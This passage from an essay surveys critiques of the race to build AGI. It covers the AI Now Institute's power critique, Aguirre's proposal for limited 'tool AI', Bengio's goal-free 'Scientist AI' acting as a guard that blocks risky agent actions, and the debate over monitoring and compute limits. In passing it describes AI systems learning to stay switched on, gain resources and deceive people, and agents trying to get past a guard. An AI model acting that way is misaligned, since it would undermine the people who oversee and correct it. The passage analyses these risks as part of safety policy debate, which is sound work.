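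Gebru and Torres are more convincing about who gets to define safety. If a developer recruits mainly people with similar beliefs about the future, they may overlook harms that others would notice. Salvaggio suspects such a filter exists, because few students train for a career they consider impossible or undesirable. Researchers could test whether a developer's staff overlook harms by asking them to list a model's dangers, then asking teachers, nurses or union officials to do the same. If the lists are similar, the staff's beliefs have done little harm.

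### Power

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, is more concerned with how companies benefit from the idea of AGI today. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". If a machine that can cure diseases and end poverty is a few years away, almost any amount of spending, energy use or market power can seem justified. Faults in current products look temporary, and rules that slow companies down look like a threat to everybody.

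The promise can also make developers seem indispensable. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects to the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its builders can keep people safe from it. Governments have adopted similar language. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha argues that such terms misdirect public concern and hinder good regulation.

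This suggests that outsiders should be wary when a company argues that its judgement should be trusted because AGI is near. A company that sincerely fears AGI should want others to be able to check its work and overrule it. The governance structures at OpenAI and Anthropic partly meet this standard, but no outsider has yet seen them stop a profitable release.

AAAI's report raises doubt about whether companies benefit from saying that their technology might end humanity. Such warnings invite regulation and worry customers. Some of the gravest came from people who had resigned and no longer had a product to promote. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for binding rules, which doesn't look like an attempt to avoid them. A critic could answer that large companies can afford rules that would ruin a start-up.

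The rules that AGI-focused developers support would be better evidence of their motives than their speeches. The power critique is weaker if they support measures that cost them money and slow them down, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model does AI research, and stronger if they back only rules that keep out competitors. A company may also honestly fear AGI while enjoying the influence that comes from being the expert on it.

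### Aguirre's case for tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, rejects the race to build AGI because he takes AGI seriously. In his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high capability, autonomy and generality. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but narrow, and it does nothing unless someone runs it. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. A system with all three properties could do most of what people do without their involvement.

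Aguirre asks readers to judge each possible catastrophe by whether such AI would make it newly possible, whether anyone would benefit from what causes it, and whether any institution could prevent it. In war, for example, generals might have to defer constantly to an AI, or put it in charge, to avoid giving the enemy an advantage. Every side would have a reason to do this even if all of them preferred human command. People could lose control in this way even if the AI never misbehaved.

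He wants developers to build "tool AI" instead, which lacks at least one of the three properties and stays under human control. To stop companies from going further, he proposes limits on the computing power they can use to train and run a system, and the strictest legal liability for systems that combine all three properties. Developers would then start their safety work before training, by deciding how much autonomy and generality to build in, instead of adding safeguards to a finished system.

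### Bengio's case for AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio favors building AI that is intelligent but has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that AI becomes dangerous when developers train it to act in the world and pursue goals. Such an AI may learn that staying switched on and gaining resources would help with almost any goal. Training it to imitate or please people adds to the risk, because people deceive each other and try to protect themselves.

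Bengio's alternative, "Scientist AI", would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would propose theories that could explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer instead of one confident reply. Scientists could use it to develop treatments or plan experiments. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

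Scientist AI could also guard other systems. Before an AI agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. This would be useful even if most companies kept building agents. Researchers could measure how many dangerous actions the guard caught and how many harmless ones it blocked, first on recorded cases and then on agents trying to get past it.

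Removing an AI's goals doesn't guarantee that people will use it safely. Somebody could turn the scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve an aim and automatically carrying out the answer. The designers would therefore have to control who can use it and for what, and those are questions of deployment, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would say.

### What happens if careful developers stop

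Tools also have a commercial weakness, because a coding agent that works alone for a day is worth more to most customers than one that waits for approval at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in control, but they see the same problem with requiring a person to approve every action. The person either starts approving everything without looking or loses business to a less safe competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer monitoring and automatic limits, which leave the system more freedom.

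Another reply based on competition is that a developer that abstained would leave the field to less careful ones, which is close to the argument for staying at the frontier. If Anthropic built only tools, its customers could buy agents from someone else. But this reply doesn't apply to Aguirre's main proposal, which is a rule for everyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such a rule would last. They compare it with controls on nuclear weapons, which work as well as they do because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equally reliable bottleneck, and one breakthrough that let developers train models with less computing power could make a limit on it ineffective. Governments might respond by controlling open models, publications or even the movement of researchers. Aguirre could lower the limits as training became more efficient, but they would then start to restrict ordinary research.

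Evidence could settle part of this debate. If customers bought large numbers of products with less autonomy, or insurers charged much less to cover them, a developer could follow Aguirre's advice without going out of business. Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" might provide an early test, if the company sticks to the limits it has set. It is harder to find out whether countries would obey a shared rule, since they would have to try it.

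### Where the critics disagree

Aguirre and Bengio agree with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that developers should stop treating AGI as the goal, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distrust generality because it lets researchers avoid saying what a system is for. Aguirre accepts a general system if it isn't also highly capable and autonomous. Bengio wants an AI that understands as much of the world as possible, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues might consider another version of the same vague goal.

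The critics also disagree about which dangers to prioritize. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements settled the matter. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they expect inequality, surveillance and job losses to matter more. Aguirre and Bengio think the danger is already credible enough to restrict what companies build, because it could be too late by the time anyone was sure.

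The disagreement matters most for policy, because measures against one danger can worsen another. Limiting the most capable AI to a few supervised developers might make it easier to prevent a loss of control, but it would also concentrate power, which worries the AI Now Institute. Sharing powerful models widely would spread power and help defenders, but nobody could withdraw a model that proved dangerous. A developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights therefore can't fully satisfy both those worried about loss of control and those worried about concentrated power.

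People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on some safety practices. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), by Kapoor and colleagues, describes where the normal-technology view agrees with that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses people. They accept that nobody has solved alignment, so safety can't depend on training alone. They want to keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself, require developers to be open and submit to independent audits, and prevent AI from improving itself without anyone monitoring it. A developer could adopt all these measures without first deciding whether it believed in AGI.
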